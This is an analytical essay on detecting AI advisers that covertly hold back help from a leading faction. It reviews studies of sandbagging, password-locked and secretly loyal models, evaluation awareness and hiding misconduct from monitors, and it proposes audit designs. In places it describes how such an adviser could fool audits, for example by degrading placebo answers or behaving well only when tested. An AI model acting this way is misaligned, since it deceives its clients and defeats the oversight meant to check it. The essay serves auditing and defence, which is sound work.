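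In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined over 350 models, mainly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, where each question had three wrong answers, two models that both erred chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random picking. Random picking is a weak baseline because some wrong answers would tempt anybody, but the overlap also varied with the models' origins. Models from the same developer shared more errors on both leaderboards in the study, as did models with the same architecture where the data recorded it.

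Accurate models also shared more errors than inaccurate ones, even when they came from different developers. A faction would most like to compare its adviser's advice with that of the strongest models, but this comparison is the least likely to reveal what the adviser has missed.

A peer model may also misgrade the adviser. Kim and colleagues found that a model judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it approves wrong answers that it would have given too. It underrates more accurate models, because it rejects correct answers to questions that it gets wrong. If an honest adviser proposed an encirclement that the judge didn't understand, the judge could well mark it as a blunder.

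*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) covers questions closer to wars and elections. Spiro collected forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they move together exactly. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

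The correlation figure overstates how much the models' failings have in common. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models, so even unrelated forecasts would have correlated errors. If half the questions resolve as yes and two forecasters guess independently around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, their errors would correlate at 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86. Better evidence of a common failing is that all three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The models are also old by now.

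Shared errors greatly reduce what extra opinions are worth. If every pair of advisers has errors correlated at ρ, then n opinions are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.591 between different small models on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. At that rate thirty opinions are worth 1.65 independent ones, and a faction that consults one peer goes from 1 opinion to about 1.26. The correlation for strong models giving military or political advice could be higher or lower.

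Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to compare the advice with that of a model from another developer. The study of Fermi problems could not distinguish models of the same family from unrelated ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which examined models acting as judges, found that the benefit of mixing families varied by dataset. It also tested two judges that differed only in the random seed that sets the starting conditions for training. The second judge counted as only 0.11 of an independent one, so two versions of the same model from one vendor provide little more than one opinion.

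A majority vote can go wrong when a group of similar models outnumbers the rest. On one benchmark, the majority of judges in that study was wrong about 319 items, and removing a single cluster of judges that tended to err together corrected the majority on 150 of them. But someone who doesn't already know the answers can't tell which cluster to remove.

A faction should therefore treat agreement and disagreement between models differently. Suppose North's adviser has named no decisive option, North thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that one exists, and a peer model would never invent one. If the peer is independent and would find a real option 80 per cent of the time, its failure to find one lowers the chance to 17 per cent. If the peer would find only 20 per cent of the options the adviser missed, because it tends to miss the same ones, its failure lowers the chance only to 44 per cent.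 A peer that does propose the encirclement helps North whether or not it is independent.

These studies measured mistakes, but models could also agree because they are withholding the same help. One developer's rule against domination might affect all its models, and several developers might each reward their models for repeat business. Models from competing companies are less likely to share a reason for preferring a stalemate, and a faction can ask who owns each company and who else it serves. The faction can also consult human forecasters. In Spiro's study, Metaculus's forecasters were considerably more accurate than any of the three models, although the models had only the question and some background to go on.

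### A weaker model as a floor

A faction may have more reason to trust a weak model than a strong one if the weak model seems unable to plan a deception or if outsiders have studied it for longer. Suppose a reference model of this kind recommends the frontal attack, worth 0.70, when the adviser has told North to hold. The adviser's recommendation is then worth 0.15 less than that of a model it should outperform.

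A single miss could be bad luck, so North has to compare the adviser with the reference model over many questions. Suppose an honest adviser would miss one in ten of the good options that the reference model finds. Over twenty such questions it would miss about two, and the probability of its missing ten or more is under one in 100,000. If the adviser did miss ten, North could rule out luck, but not some peculiar weakness in the adviser. A weakness would be a more plausible explanation if the misses were as common when North was behind as when it was ahead.

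An adviser can pass this test and still hold a great deal back. If it recommends the frontal attack, it matches the reference model exactly while falling 0.15 short of the encirclement. Where w is the reference model's recommendation, the most that the test can guarantee is that

S ≤ p(a*) − p(w)

The adviser could tell South everything it knows and give North only what the weaker model would have offered, and its advice would still never fall below the floor set by the weaker model. As advisers improve, they have more room to do this, unless the factions also find stronger models they can trust for comparison.

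### The auditing game

In the AI Security Institute's auditing game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025), the models under suspicion exploited this gap. The auditors received five models and the results of several tests of reasoning, programming, science and computer security. They could compare each one with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a weaker model that they knew to be harmless.

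Two of the five, Cedar and Oak, were sandbaggers that the builders had made from a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Cedar underperformed on most of the tests unless its input contained a password, while Oak underperformed only on computer-security challenges. The other three did not sandbag, but the builders had given two of them odd habits to attract suspicion. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. The third, Yew, was a copy of the reference model with extra layers that had no effect, added to make it appear larger.

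The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models, Oak, correctly. They rated each innocent model at least 90 per cent likely to be sandbagging and gave Cedar only 25 per cent, reporting that it was "the only model that should be deployed". The rules may have encouraged overconfidence, since the auditors could win only by accusing a sandbagger with at least 90 per cent confidence.

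They then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. This time they classified two of the five correctly, while coin tosses would have averaged 2.5. They correctly flagged Cedar and cleared Maple, but failed to flag Oak.

Cedar escaped detection at first because the builders had trained it to imitate the weaker reference model. They had it match the probabilities that the reference model assigned to every possible next word, as well as the words it chose. Cedar then made the same kinds of mistakes as the reference model, even on a task it had never trained on. One question from that task listed a clarinet, a couch, a flute, four chairs, five trombones and several other objects, and asked how many were musical instruments. With its password, Cedar gave the correct answer, 11. Without the password, it miscounted and answered 8, and the reference model also miscounted and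 answered 6.

Black-box tests fail to detect such errors because an honest weak model would produce the same kind of output. In a practice round, the auditors had caught a model whose builders used examples of deliberate failure to teach it to underperform, because some of its errors were obviously intentional. Changing the prompt did not expose Cedar either, and many prompts, including irrelevant ones such as Bible verses, improved the innocent models just as much.

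Comparison with a reference model can mislead auditors, as the results for the innocent models show. Yew was the reference model itself, so it performed the same, but the auditors were 95 per cent sure that it was sandbagging because they had expected a model of its apparent size to do better. Auditors could suspect an adviser for the same reason if its maker exaggerates its abilities. The reference model was also surprisingly good at tic-tac-toe, winning or drawing 97 per cent of its games against a perfect opponent. Some larger models did worse although nobody had trained them to lose, so a stronger model doing worse than a weaker one on that test was not a sign of sandbagging.

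The game's rules barred auditors from using comparisons between the suspects as evidence. The game therefore tested the weaker model as a floor, but it did not test comparison with a second adviser of similar strength, which a faction is free to use.

Cedar's internal activity gave the auditors better evidence of its sandbagging than its answers did. The auditors used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. They had each model play honest and dishonest characters making statements, and trained the probes to tell the two apart. The probes gave Cedar high deception scores on many of the tests, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives and did not work at all on Oak. The auditors had no way to tell real signals from spurious ones, so they largely ignored the correct warning about Cedar.

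### Training that restores ability

The auditors exposed Cedar through elicitation. They trained it repeatedly on one transcript of a stronger model solving a test problem, then measured how much its score rose on the rest of the test. One worked example cannot teach much science or programming, so a jump in the score suggests that the model already had the ability.

The method restored full performance in both sandbaggers, but Taylor and colleagues established this for Oak only after the game, because the auditors had run out of time to try it on the security challenges. The method raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, while its password raised it by only 13, so the size of the improvement was not a reliable measure of how much Oak had been withholding.

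Innocent models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the reference model gained 10 on a set of reasoning problems. Ordinary models often have ability they don't use, perhaps because they misread what a task requires or handle a tool clumsily. In a commentary on the experiment, Taylor and Bloom acknowledge that a password lock has the same structure as this kind of innocent failure, since in both cases the model does better when some circumstance changes. A faction that saw its adviser improve after training would therefore know that the adviser could have done better, but not that it had held back on purpose.

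The AI Security Institute regards this training as better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Many factions would accept that, since North needs good advice more than it needs to know whether its adviser is sandbagging. But training a model requires access to its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. North would have access if the adviser were publicly downloadable. Otherwise it would need the developer to do the training.

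The choice of training tasks also matters. When the researchers trained Cedar on one task, it improved on most of the others, but training Oak on tasks where it was already doing its best did almost nothing for its performance on the security challenges. A balancing adviser would be more like Oak, because it would hold back only when its client was ahead. Training it on examples of good defensive advice might therefore not improve its advice to a leader, and to write examples of good advice for a leader, someone would already have to know the decisive move. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not restore their performance either, so covert underperformance does not necessarily rely on the same mechanism as open refusal.

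The experiment was too small to show how often any of these methods would succeed. It involved ten models, including those in the practice round, and one team of auditors. Both sandbaggers in the main game came from the same base model, and the builders had trained the behaviour into them. Such models may be harder to catch than one that has to reason about when to hold back, but they may also respond better to elicitation, since a model that underperformed in pursuit of a goal might resist the training. Unlike the tests, advice about a war has no clear right answers, so poor advice is harder to recognise and good examples are harder to write.

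Some later work restores hidden ability without retraining. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) studied three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice science questions. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which adds to a running internal state. The researchers averaged this state over questions a model answered honestly and over questions where it sandbagged, and took the difference between the averages as a direction. Then, while the model was sandbagging, they reset its state along that direction to the honest value at a single layer.

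Tan and colleagues report that the change has to come after the model has finished registering that it should sandbag and before it settles on an answer. The change recovered most of the hidden ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96 per cent. It failed on all the models that had undergone circuit breaking, training that alters the internal state across many layers at once. For those models, they stored the internal activity that the password produced and replayed it during questions without the password, which restored full performance. A wrong password in the same format worked about as well.

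North could not simply copy this procedure, even with the adviser's weights, because it requires examples of the model answering honestly. Tan and colleagues had these because they had installed the locks themselves. If a balancing adviser is honest with a losing client, North could use the answers it received while losing. But a losing army's questions differ from a winning army's in many ways unrelated to whether the adviser is holding back, and the calculated direction would mix in all of those differences. The same paper cites work by Ryd and colleagues, also from 2026, that elicits ability by training a model on weak demonstrations and then using reinforcement learning to reward good results. That might ease the shortage of expert examples, although somebody would still have to judge which advice was good.

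### How convincing a pretence of weakness can be

Cedar's builders worked to make its failures look natural, and the failures of a model without such help might be less convincing. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, set three conditions for a convincing reduction in performance. The model must reach the intended score, lose more accuracy on hard questions than on easy ones, as a weaker model does, and make the same kinds of error as that weaker model.

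Asking models to underperform by a set amount worked badly. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro normally scored about 97 per cent. When told to aim for 80 per cent of their ability, they still scored about 97 per cent. When told to aim for 40 per cent, they fell to 22 and 13 per cent respectively, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A model this imprecise would have trouble keeping a contest level. But these models were told to hit a number, and choosing slightly worse advice for the leading side could be easier.

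Training gave far better control of the score. Gan and colleagues trained a small model on the answers of an even smaller one and could then bring its score to within about 2 points of a target, over part of the range. On multiple-choice questions, the trained model could still be detected by its errors. When they pushed its score very low, up to 97 per cent of its new errors fell on a single answer letter. Even when it matched the smaller model's accuracy, it got more of the hard questions right and more of the easy ones wrong than a naturally weak model would. But on tasks that involved calling software tools, its errors closely resembled the smaller model's.

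The contrast with Cedar may come from training, since Cedar's builders matched the weaker model's probabilities, while the small model here learned mainly from finished answers. An adversary who knew about the telltale letter could also correct for it. More generally, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) caution in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* that a detector that catches a fixed case of sandbagging may not catch one that adapts.

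Military advice has no multiple-choice answer letters to count, but North could still examine which decisions its adviser gets wrong. If the adviser handles complicated supply problems well but repeatedly overlooks a simple encirclement, its failures don't look like those of a weak model. For this test, somebody must rate the difficulty of each decision without knowing what the adviser recommended. The test would miss an adviser that imitated a real weaker model closely enough.

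## Asking what the adviser would say if the position were different

A faction such as North could also check its adviser for balancing by describing the same decision twice, once as the winning side and once as the losing side, and comparing the answers. This method doesn't require a second model that is both strong and honest, but the two descriptions must differ only in who is ahead, and the adviser must not be able to tell that it is being tested.

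### Checks that need no right answer

Nobody can verify every evaluation by a chess engine that beats all human players, but any player can see that a position should be worth the same to White as its mirror image is to Black. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) builds a general method on this kind of observation. A consistency check is a rule that links the true answers to related questions. If a model's answers break the rule, at least one must be wrong, although the check does not show which.

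They tried the method on Leela Chess Zero, an engine that rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Exchanging the two players' positions changed the rating by more than 0.05 on only 0.4 per cent of 400,000 boards. Rotating or reflecting boards without pawns, which should not matter either, changed it by more than 0.05 on 20.2 per cent of 200,000 boards. Leela has no motive to favour one orientation of the board, so inconsistency alone is poor evidence of dishonesty.

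Exchanging the armies' positions in the same way would expose favouritism, such as an adviser recommending encirclement to North but telling South to hold in the identical position. A balancing adviser would pass this test, because it tells whichever army is ahead to hold. To catch it, a tester has to change whether the advised army is ahead, but a leading army and a trailing one need not receive the same advice.

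One strict rule does survive. If one side must win, North's chance of winning after an encirclement and South's chance after the same encirclement must add up to 1, whoever is asking. North could ask for its own chance and then, in a new conversation, pose as a South officer who fears being encircled. Suppose the adviser tells North 0.60 and tells the supposed officer 0.15, which add up to only 0.75. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure such a conflict by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against both answers. For answers p and q about an event and its opposite, the measure is

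V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

Here V is about 0.08. They count a V of 0.01 or more as a violation. A V of 0.01 is roughly the result of giving an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.6.

North could also pose as South and ask what South should fear most. An adviser that does its best for the losing side ought to warn South about the encirclement it kept from North. Neither study tried this, and it would work only if North knew enough about South's position to pose convincingly, but it could both expose the adviser and reveal the plan it withheld.

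Fluri and colleagues hoped that consistency checks might detect lies, assuming that truthful answers are easier to keep consistent. They also warned that passing the checks does not make a model trustworthy. Paleka and colleagues found that forecasting models with more consistent answers tended to be more accurate, but adjusting a model's forecasts to satisfy particular checks made them neither more consistent on other checks nor more accurate. A developer could likewise train an adviser to pass the published checks, so a faction should keep some of its own checks private.

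### Eight versions of one decision

To test for balancing directly, an auditor has to change the lead without changing the decision. Moving more of North's troops to the front would raise its lead, but would also make the encirclement easier. Instead, the auditor can change something distant, with one version in which North's ally has just captured South's main port and another in which South's ally has just captured North's. The roads, the weather and the forces near the encirclement stay the same.

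The auditor also varies which army is asking and whether the decision can affect who wins. For the last of these, the audit needs a placebo decision, a comparable decision that cannot affect who wins. North might ask how to evacuate civilians from a flooded province far from the fighting, which also involves moving thousands of people along bad roads. Two leads, two armies and two kinds of decision make eight versions. The audit then runs as follows:

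1. Experts rank the options in every version before anyone consults the adviser.
2. The auditor puts each version to the adviser many times, in several wordings and always in a new conversation.
3. An assistant removes the armies' names and any remark about who is ahead from the answers, then shuffles them.
4. Graders who do not know which version produced an answer score how much quality it loses, from 0 for advice as good as the best option to 1 for advice as bad as the worst.
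5. The auditor averages the scores for each version and compares them.

The experts' ranking provides an independent standard for scoring advice. Graders who knew which version of the position the advice was for might read timidity into any advice given to a leader because they were looking for it. The score is again the advice's shortfall from the best option, as a share of the gap between the best and worst options.

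Suppose the audit gives these results, averaged over both armies:

| Quality lost | Client ahead | Client behind | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive questions | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Placebo decisions | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The estimate of balancing is the difference between the two differences:

(0.20 − 0.05) − (0.06 − 0.05) = 0.14

Statisticians call this method difference-in-differences. Subtracting 0.05 from 0.20 removes any weakness that affects leaders and trailing clients equally, such as a poor grasp of encirclements or a steady excess of caution. The remaining 0.15 could still come from something harmless about being ahead. For example, the model might answer more carelessly when the description is confident. Such a habit should also affect advice about the flood, where being ahead adds only 0.01 to the client's loss. Subtracting that leaves 0.14, the extra loss when the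 client is ahead and the decision could settle the war.

Swapping the armies' positions separates balancing from favouritism. Suppose that on decisive questions North loses 0.25 when ahead and 0.10 when behind, while South loses 0.15 when ahead and 0 when behind. Averaged over the two armies, the loss is again 0.20 when ahead and 0.05 when behind. North's advice is worse than South's by 0.10 whether the army is ahead or behind, which is favouritism. Both armies lose 0.15 more when ahead, which points to balancing. The audit can make these comparisons even if North has led throughout the real war.

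The estimate also needs enough answers to be precise. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 and each of the four averages is taken over 100 independent answers, the standard error is √(4 × 0.25² / 100), or 0.05, and the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.24. With 25 answers each, it runs from −0.06 to 0.34 and includes zero. A hundred answers about one encirclement are little guide to other decisions, so an auditor should spread the questions over many decisions.

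An adviser that knew the method could defeat the subtraction by also giving bad advice about floods to clients who are ahead. If it lost 0.20 on placebo decisions when the client was ahead, the estimate would fall to zero. But North would then get plainly poor advice on matters its own staff may find easier to judge.

### When good advice should change with the lead

Suppose a raid is equally likely to succeed or fail, and an army's chance of winning the war would be 0.90 after a success and 0.10 after a failure. Raiding then gives the army a 0.50 chance of winning. An army that would have a 0.70 chance without the raid should refuse, and one that would have a 0.30 chance should raid. An adviser that recommends these choices has a shortfall of zero in both cases, even though its recommendation reverses.

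An auditor who only counted changed recommendations would accuse this honest adviser, so the experts have to rank the options separately for an army that is ahead and one that is behind. This is a problem for the graders, who shouldn't know who was ahead but need to know it to apply the right ranking. The graders could instead record which option an answer recommends and how well it explains the plan, and someone else could look up how the experts ranked that option. Another solution is to use only decisions where the best option is the same whether the army is ahead or behind.

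The placebo comparison cannot remove every difference in advice that has an honest reason. Fear of escalation, for example, may justify advising against an encirclement but has no bearing on a flood. The experts therefore have to rank the options by the client's own weights for casualties and escalation. Otherwise, an estimate of 0.14 reflects the experts' ranking as much as the adviser's behavior.

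### How much any edit matters

Language models often change their answers when nothing important has changed. In *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026), researchers switched the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9 per cent of its answers. It changed 14.1 per cent when they only paraphrased one sentence, so the first figure alone is weak evidence of gender bias.

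Yang and colleagues describe every such edit as a compound treatment, because it alters the wording along with the fact of interest. They therefore compare the edit with paraphrases that change about the same number of words. When they applied this method to an earlier study of medical decisions, only 5 of 120 tests still showed a significant effect. However, the method did confirm a small but clear gender bias in how models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

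For North, the control would be a version that words the news from the ports differently but leaves the lead unchanged. Ordinary sensitivity to wording is less likely to distort the difference-in-differences estimate than a count of changed answers, because random changes should improve advice about as often as they worsen it. A balancing adviser's errors would run in one direction. A single phrase could still lower the quality of every answer in one version, so the auditor needs several wordings.

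An edit can also make a story inconsistent if it changes one fact and leaves related facts alone. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gives the example of an altered medical record in which the patient's age and menopausal status no longer match. If North has lost its main port, its description should not still mention daily shipments. Yet each correction changes something else that might affect the decision, so an auditor has to choose how many to make.

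Changing the armies' names may not conceal who they are, either. *Position* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems for fairness, notes that models infer a person's group from indirect clues such as names and hobbies. A description of North's terrain or weapons could identify it in the same way. The paper also recommends fixing the random settings when comparing paired questions. A client that reaches its adviser over the internet may not control those settings, and would have to ask each question repeatedly instead.

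### The boss's bonus

An experiment in *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) shows how most of this design works in practice. Eight models from eight companies advised a fictional firm on whether to fund an investment. The firm's CEO would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In half the trials, the firm was due to pass that target by $40,000. In the other half, it was due to miss by $30,000, so cutting the investment could secure the bonus.

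The researchers changed two sentences in the instructions between conditions. These sentences told the model that it reported to the CEO, the board of directors or an external auditor, and that it was independent of the other two. The rest of the instructions, including an order to be objective, stayed the same. The experiment produced 5,757 successful trials, each in a separate conversation. Models answered with a dollar amount, so the researchers could score most answers without anyone's judgement. Two human checkers reviewed 100 answers without seeing the automated scores, and their results closely matched those scores, though one checker was the study's lead author.

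Models reporting to the CEO cut the investment by 8.1 percentage points more when the bonus was at stake than when it was safe. For models reporting to the auditor, the difference was 4.3 points. Some of the response common to both groups may be reasonable, because any adviser might cut spending when income is about to miss a target. Subtracting the auditor group's 4.3 points from the CEO group's 8.1 leaves 3.8 points that depend on whom the model reports to.

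This main result is weak. The p-value is 0.065 on a one-sided test, which looks only for an effect in the predicted direction, and 0.129 on a two-sided test. The 95 per cent interval, from −1.1 to 8.6 points, includes zero. Comparing the CEO with the board and auditor together gave 4.2 points and a one-sided p-value of 0.027, but So and Imas did not adjust for the number of comparisons they made.

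The placebo decision was whether to buy equipment that accounting rules kept out of that period's operating income, so refusing the purchase could not help the CEO. As expected, whether the bonus was at stake had no detectable effect on this decision under any of the three reporting lines.

A follow-up with four models gives better support. The researchers kept the CEO as the model's supervisor and changed who would receive the bonus. Models increased their cuts by 12.2 points when the bonus went to the supervisor and by 4.2 when it went to another executive. This 8.0-point gap (one-sided p = 0.008) appeared in all four models. When the researchers replaced the personal bonus with an earnings target for the firm, the increase was 13.6 points. That version changed more than the recipient, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that models pursue whatever target seems to matter to the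 people they work for, not only a boss's pay.

The models also varied widely around the average. In the main experiment, five showed increases of 9.5 to 18.8 points under the CEO, while the other three showed no significant increase. The researchers chose the eight after pilot tests, partly to include models they expected to respond more or less, and several were small or already outdated. A faction would therefore need to audit its own adviser rather than rely on these results.

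So and Imas detected bias toward a supervisor, not balancing. No rival was competing with the firm for the model's help, and the design did not vary who was ahead. A model with this bias might serve North too eagerly by telling a general what would please him. Still, the experiment shows that two sentences can be enough to shift professional-looking advice, and that detecting a shift of a few points takes thousands of trials.

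### Searching for an unknown beneficiary

So and Imas knew whose interests to look for. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) studied auditors who lack this knowledge. They trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes to encourage violence or sabotage when a user held extreme views and the act would benefit one particular politician. The models otherwise behaved normally. They showed the loyalty in about 70 per cent of new conversations meant to trigger it, and almost never when the conversation involved a different politician.

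The researchers then applied five static tests, whose prompts stay the same whatever the model answers. In one, they asked the model about its loyalties, and in others they wrote the opening of a reply for it to continue. Each test produced 30 answers per model. The tests detected nothing when auditors knew only that a secret loyalty might exist, or when they knew what kind of situation triggered it. Once auditors knew the beneficiary, the best result for any test on any model was 17 per cent, or 5 answers in 30, and many tests still found nothing.

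When auditors knew both the beneficiary and the trigger, they risked mistaking innocent models for loyal ones. In longer automated audits, the smallest of the original models gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of conversations, although nobody had trained it to be loyal. To control for this, Lamerton and Roger replaced the beneficiary with other politicians. In the static tests, the middle-sized trained model gave loyal answers 18 per cent of the time for its real beneficiary and 4 to 8 per cent for four substitutes. North would use the same control when it exchanges the armies.

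An auditor could test every possible beneficiary with every possible trigger, but the search soon becomes too large to be practical. With 20 possible beneficiaries, 50 triggers and 20 conversations for each pair, it would take 20,000 conversations.

Balancing would probably be even harder to guess than a secret loyalty, although no one has trained a balancing model and tested this. An auditor looking for a secret loyalty may eventually try the name of its one beneficiary. A balancing adviser helps South this month and North the next, so an auditor who checked each army in turn for special treatment might conclude that neither was favored.

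The inference, though, applies to an auditor who is still guessing what to test. Once an auditor suspects balancing, there is only one combination to test, with the lead as the trigger and whoever is behind as the beneficiary. The static tests also mostly tried to get a model to reveal its loyalty, and did not score pairs of decisions. Their failure is therefore a reason not to rely on questioning the adviser, but it is weak evidence about how well a lead-swapping audit would do.

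Software can do some of the guessing. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had a language model read a few dozen job, loan or university applications and propose factors that might sway a decision. Their program then added or removed each factor and looked for a consistent effect on the decisions of seven models. It found known race and gender biases, and others that earlier manual studies had not covered, such as a preference for applicants who spoke Spanish. A program like this could well propose the lead as a factor if every question from North mentioned it.

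The more factors an auditor tests, the stronger the evidence needed for each. Arcuschin and colleagues divide the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of factors, so testing 50 would lower it to 0.001. One of their findings shows why an auditor should not trust an adviser's explanation. Across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from minority religions. Where the decision changed, it gave religion as a reason in only 12.4 per cent of its responses.

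### Advisers that recognise a test

All of this assumes that the adviser treats an invented war like a real one. A deliberate balancer that recognised the audit could give everybody its best advice until the audit ended. Models do have the ability to recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models, and for each model the classifier at the best layer distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones well above chance. It also describes an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model mentioned so often that it was being tested.

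Measurements of how well models identify tests are not very stable. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that a prompt chosen because it worked well with one model could do little better than chance with another. Their ranking of models could also change depending on which model had written the examples of ordinary use. A faction should not assume that an adviser that fails to identify a test when asked has been fooled by it.

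Telling the adviser that nobody is watching is unlikely to help. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) instructed the model Kimi K2.6 to secretly maximise subscription sales, but only when it was confident that nobody would find out. A customer then asked about the product's drawbacks. When a memo claimed that monitoring was off, the model withheld the drawbacks in only 11 per cent of conversations, often because it suspected a trap. After the researchers trained it on invented documents that made the memo believable, it withheld the drawbacks in 90 per cent.

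An experiment with DeepSeek V3.1 used a version of difference-in-differences to check that training had not simply made the model less honest. With training, cheating on programming tasks rose from 16 to 58 per cent when the model was told in the prompt that monitoring was off, and stayed at zero when it was told that monitoring was on. The difference between the changes is 42 percentage points. If training had made the model cheat more in general, both rates should have risen.

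North could do this only with access to the adviser's weights, and finding nothing would not clear the adviser. Haroen and colleagues first looked for models that hid misconduct of their own accord, but none of the 13 they tried did so reliably, so they had to give models a secret goal. Models commonly recognise tests, but it is so far much harder to find models that strategically behave well during them.

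### Replaying real decisions

The most obvious way to make a test look real is to build it from real material. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) replayed ordinary conversations with GPT-5.2 and compared the replays with traditional, hand-written evaluations. A detector that classified conversations as tests or real use correctly flagged at least 98.9 per cent of the traditional evaluations in every category and wrongly flagged 5.38 per cent of the real conversations. In the replays, three signs of test recognition all stayed within 2.6 times their rates in real use.

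North has an archive of its questions to the adviser, including their maps, spelling mistakes and half-relevant attachments. An auditor could take a question that North asked while ahead and send it again with the news from the ports reversed. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to make the altered version more realistic. Its simulator drafts several possible steps in a test, revises them using criticism from another copy of the model under test, and continues with the most realistic. In North's case, the critic would be a copy of the adviser being audited, so the auditor should keep the purpose of the test from it.

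Replaying is only a partial solution, because one question in each pair is still invented. An adviser that can read the news will know which port really fell. If its developer has updated it since the original question, it may also know how the battle ended, and advice given with that knowledge doesn't show what it would have said at the time. North's archive also contains no questions from South, so the auditor would have to invent them unless the rivals agreed to pool their records. Using small decisions that never reached the news would avoid some of these problems, but those decisions are the least likely to be decisive.

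A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters less if real questions also arouse it. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses records of the institute's own staff working with a coding assistant to separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the artificial setting. If a task seems like a test wherever it appears, the model should be just as suspicious in real use, so its behaviour in the test remains a fair guide. Questions about encircling an army may well seem like a test in either setting.

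North could use that by mixing altered questions into its daily requests for as long as the war lasts. An adviser that could not tell the altered questions from the real ones would have to give good advice on both or risk exposure. Its answers to the real questions would also form a record that an auditor could study over time, although the difficulty of those decisions could vary.

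## When even outcomes are suspicious

Results are much easier to collect than audited answers, and a client who only records results gives the adviser no test to recognise. If two rivals consult the same system and their contests keep ending level, both may suspect it. But level results are weak evidence of steering, because many rivals would finish level with honest advice or no advice at all.

### How often honest contests end level

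Suppose 30 per cent of contests end undecided, as when a price war leaves market shares where they were. If the results are independent, the chance that five in a row between the same two rivals end undecided is 0.3⁵, or 0.0024. That looks damning to the rivals, who have seen only their own contests. But if 1,000 pairs of rivals each have five contests, about two pairs should have such a run without any balancing, and the chance that at least one pair does is 91 per cent. Newspapers will hear only from the pairs that had the run. Longer histories also give more opportunities for a run, so a pair that has had twenty contests has about a 2.8 per cent chance of five consecutive stalemates somewhere among them.

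The 30 per cent average can also be the wrong figure to use. Suppose 40 per cent of the pairs are evenly matched and leave 60 per cent of their contests undecided, while the rest are lopsided and leave only 10 per cent undecided. The average is still 30 per cent, but an evenly matched pair has a 7.8 per cent chance of five stalemates in a row. The 400 such pairs among the 1,000 should produce about 31 of these runs. Evenly matched pairs probably make up an even larger share of an adviser's clients, because rivals have most reason to seek advice when they are evenly matched. These pairs are likely to draw even without the advice.

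How much five draws in a row should worry a client depends heavily on how often the clients would draw without a balancing adviser. Suppose one adviser in a hundred balances, and 80 per cent of contests with a balancing adviser end in a draw. If the clients would otherwise draw 30 per cent of the time, five draws in a row raise the probability that their adviser is balancing from 1 per cent to about 58 per cent. If they would otherwise draw 60 per cent of the time, the probability rises only to about 4 per cent.

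People also tend to notice a pattern first and calculate its odds afterwards. Bobby Fischer, a former world chess champion, claimed that the 1985 world championship match was fixed. Segal (2007), who examined the claim statistically, reports that the only concrete basis Fischer published was a run of particular moves. A match contains a great many runs that someone looking for something odd could pick out, so finding one is less remarkable than it seems. A faction that becomes suspicious and then counts past stalemates makes the same mistake. It needs to test the suspicion on new contests, because the old ones prompted it.

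Economists who look for cheating in sport have faced this problem for decades. Their better studies compare contests where somebody had a reason to cheat with similar contests where nobody had such a reason.

### The eighth win in sumo

In elite Japanese sumo, each wrestler has 15 bouts in a tournament. Eight wins guarantee a rise in the rankings, which determine his salary, and seven mean a fall. Duggan and Levitt, in *Winning Isn't Everything*, calculated that the eighth win was worth about 11 places, and any other win about three. A wrestler who enters the last day with seven wins and seven losses therefore stands to gain far more from winning than an opponent who already has eight wins would lose from defeat, so both could profit from a fixed bout.

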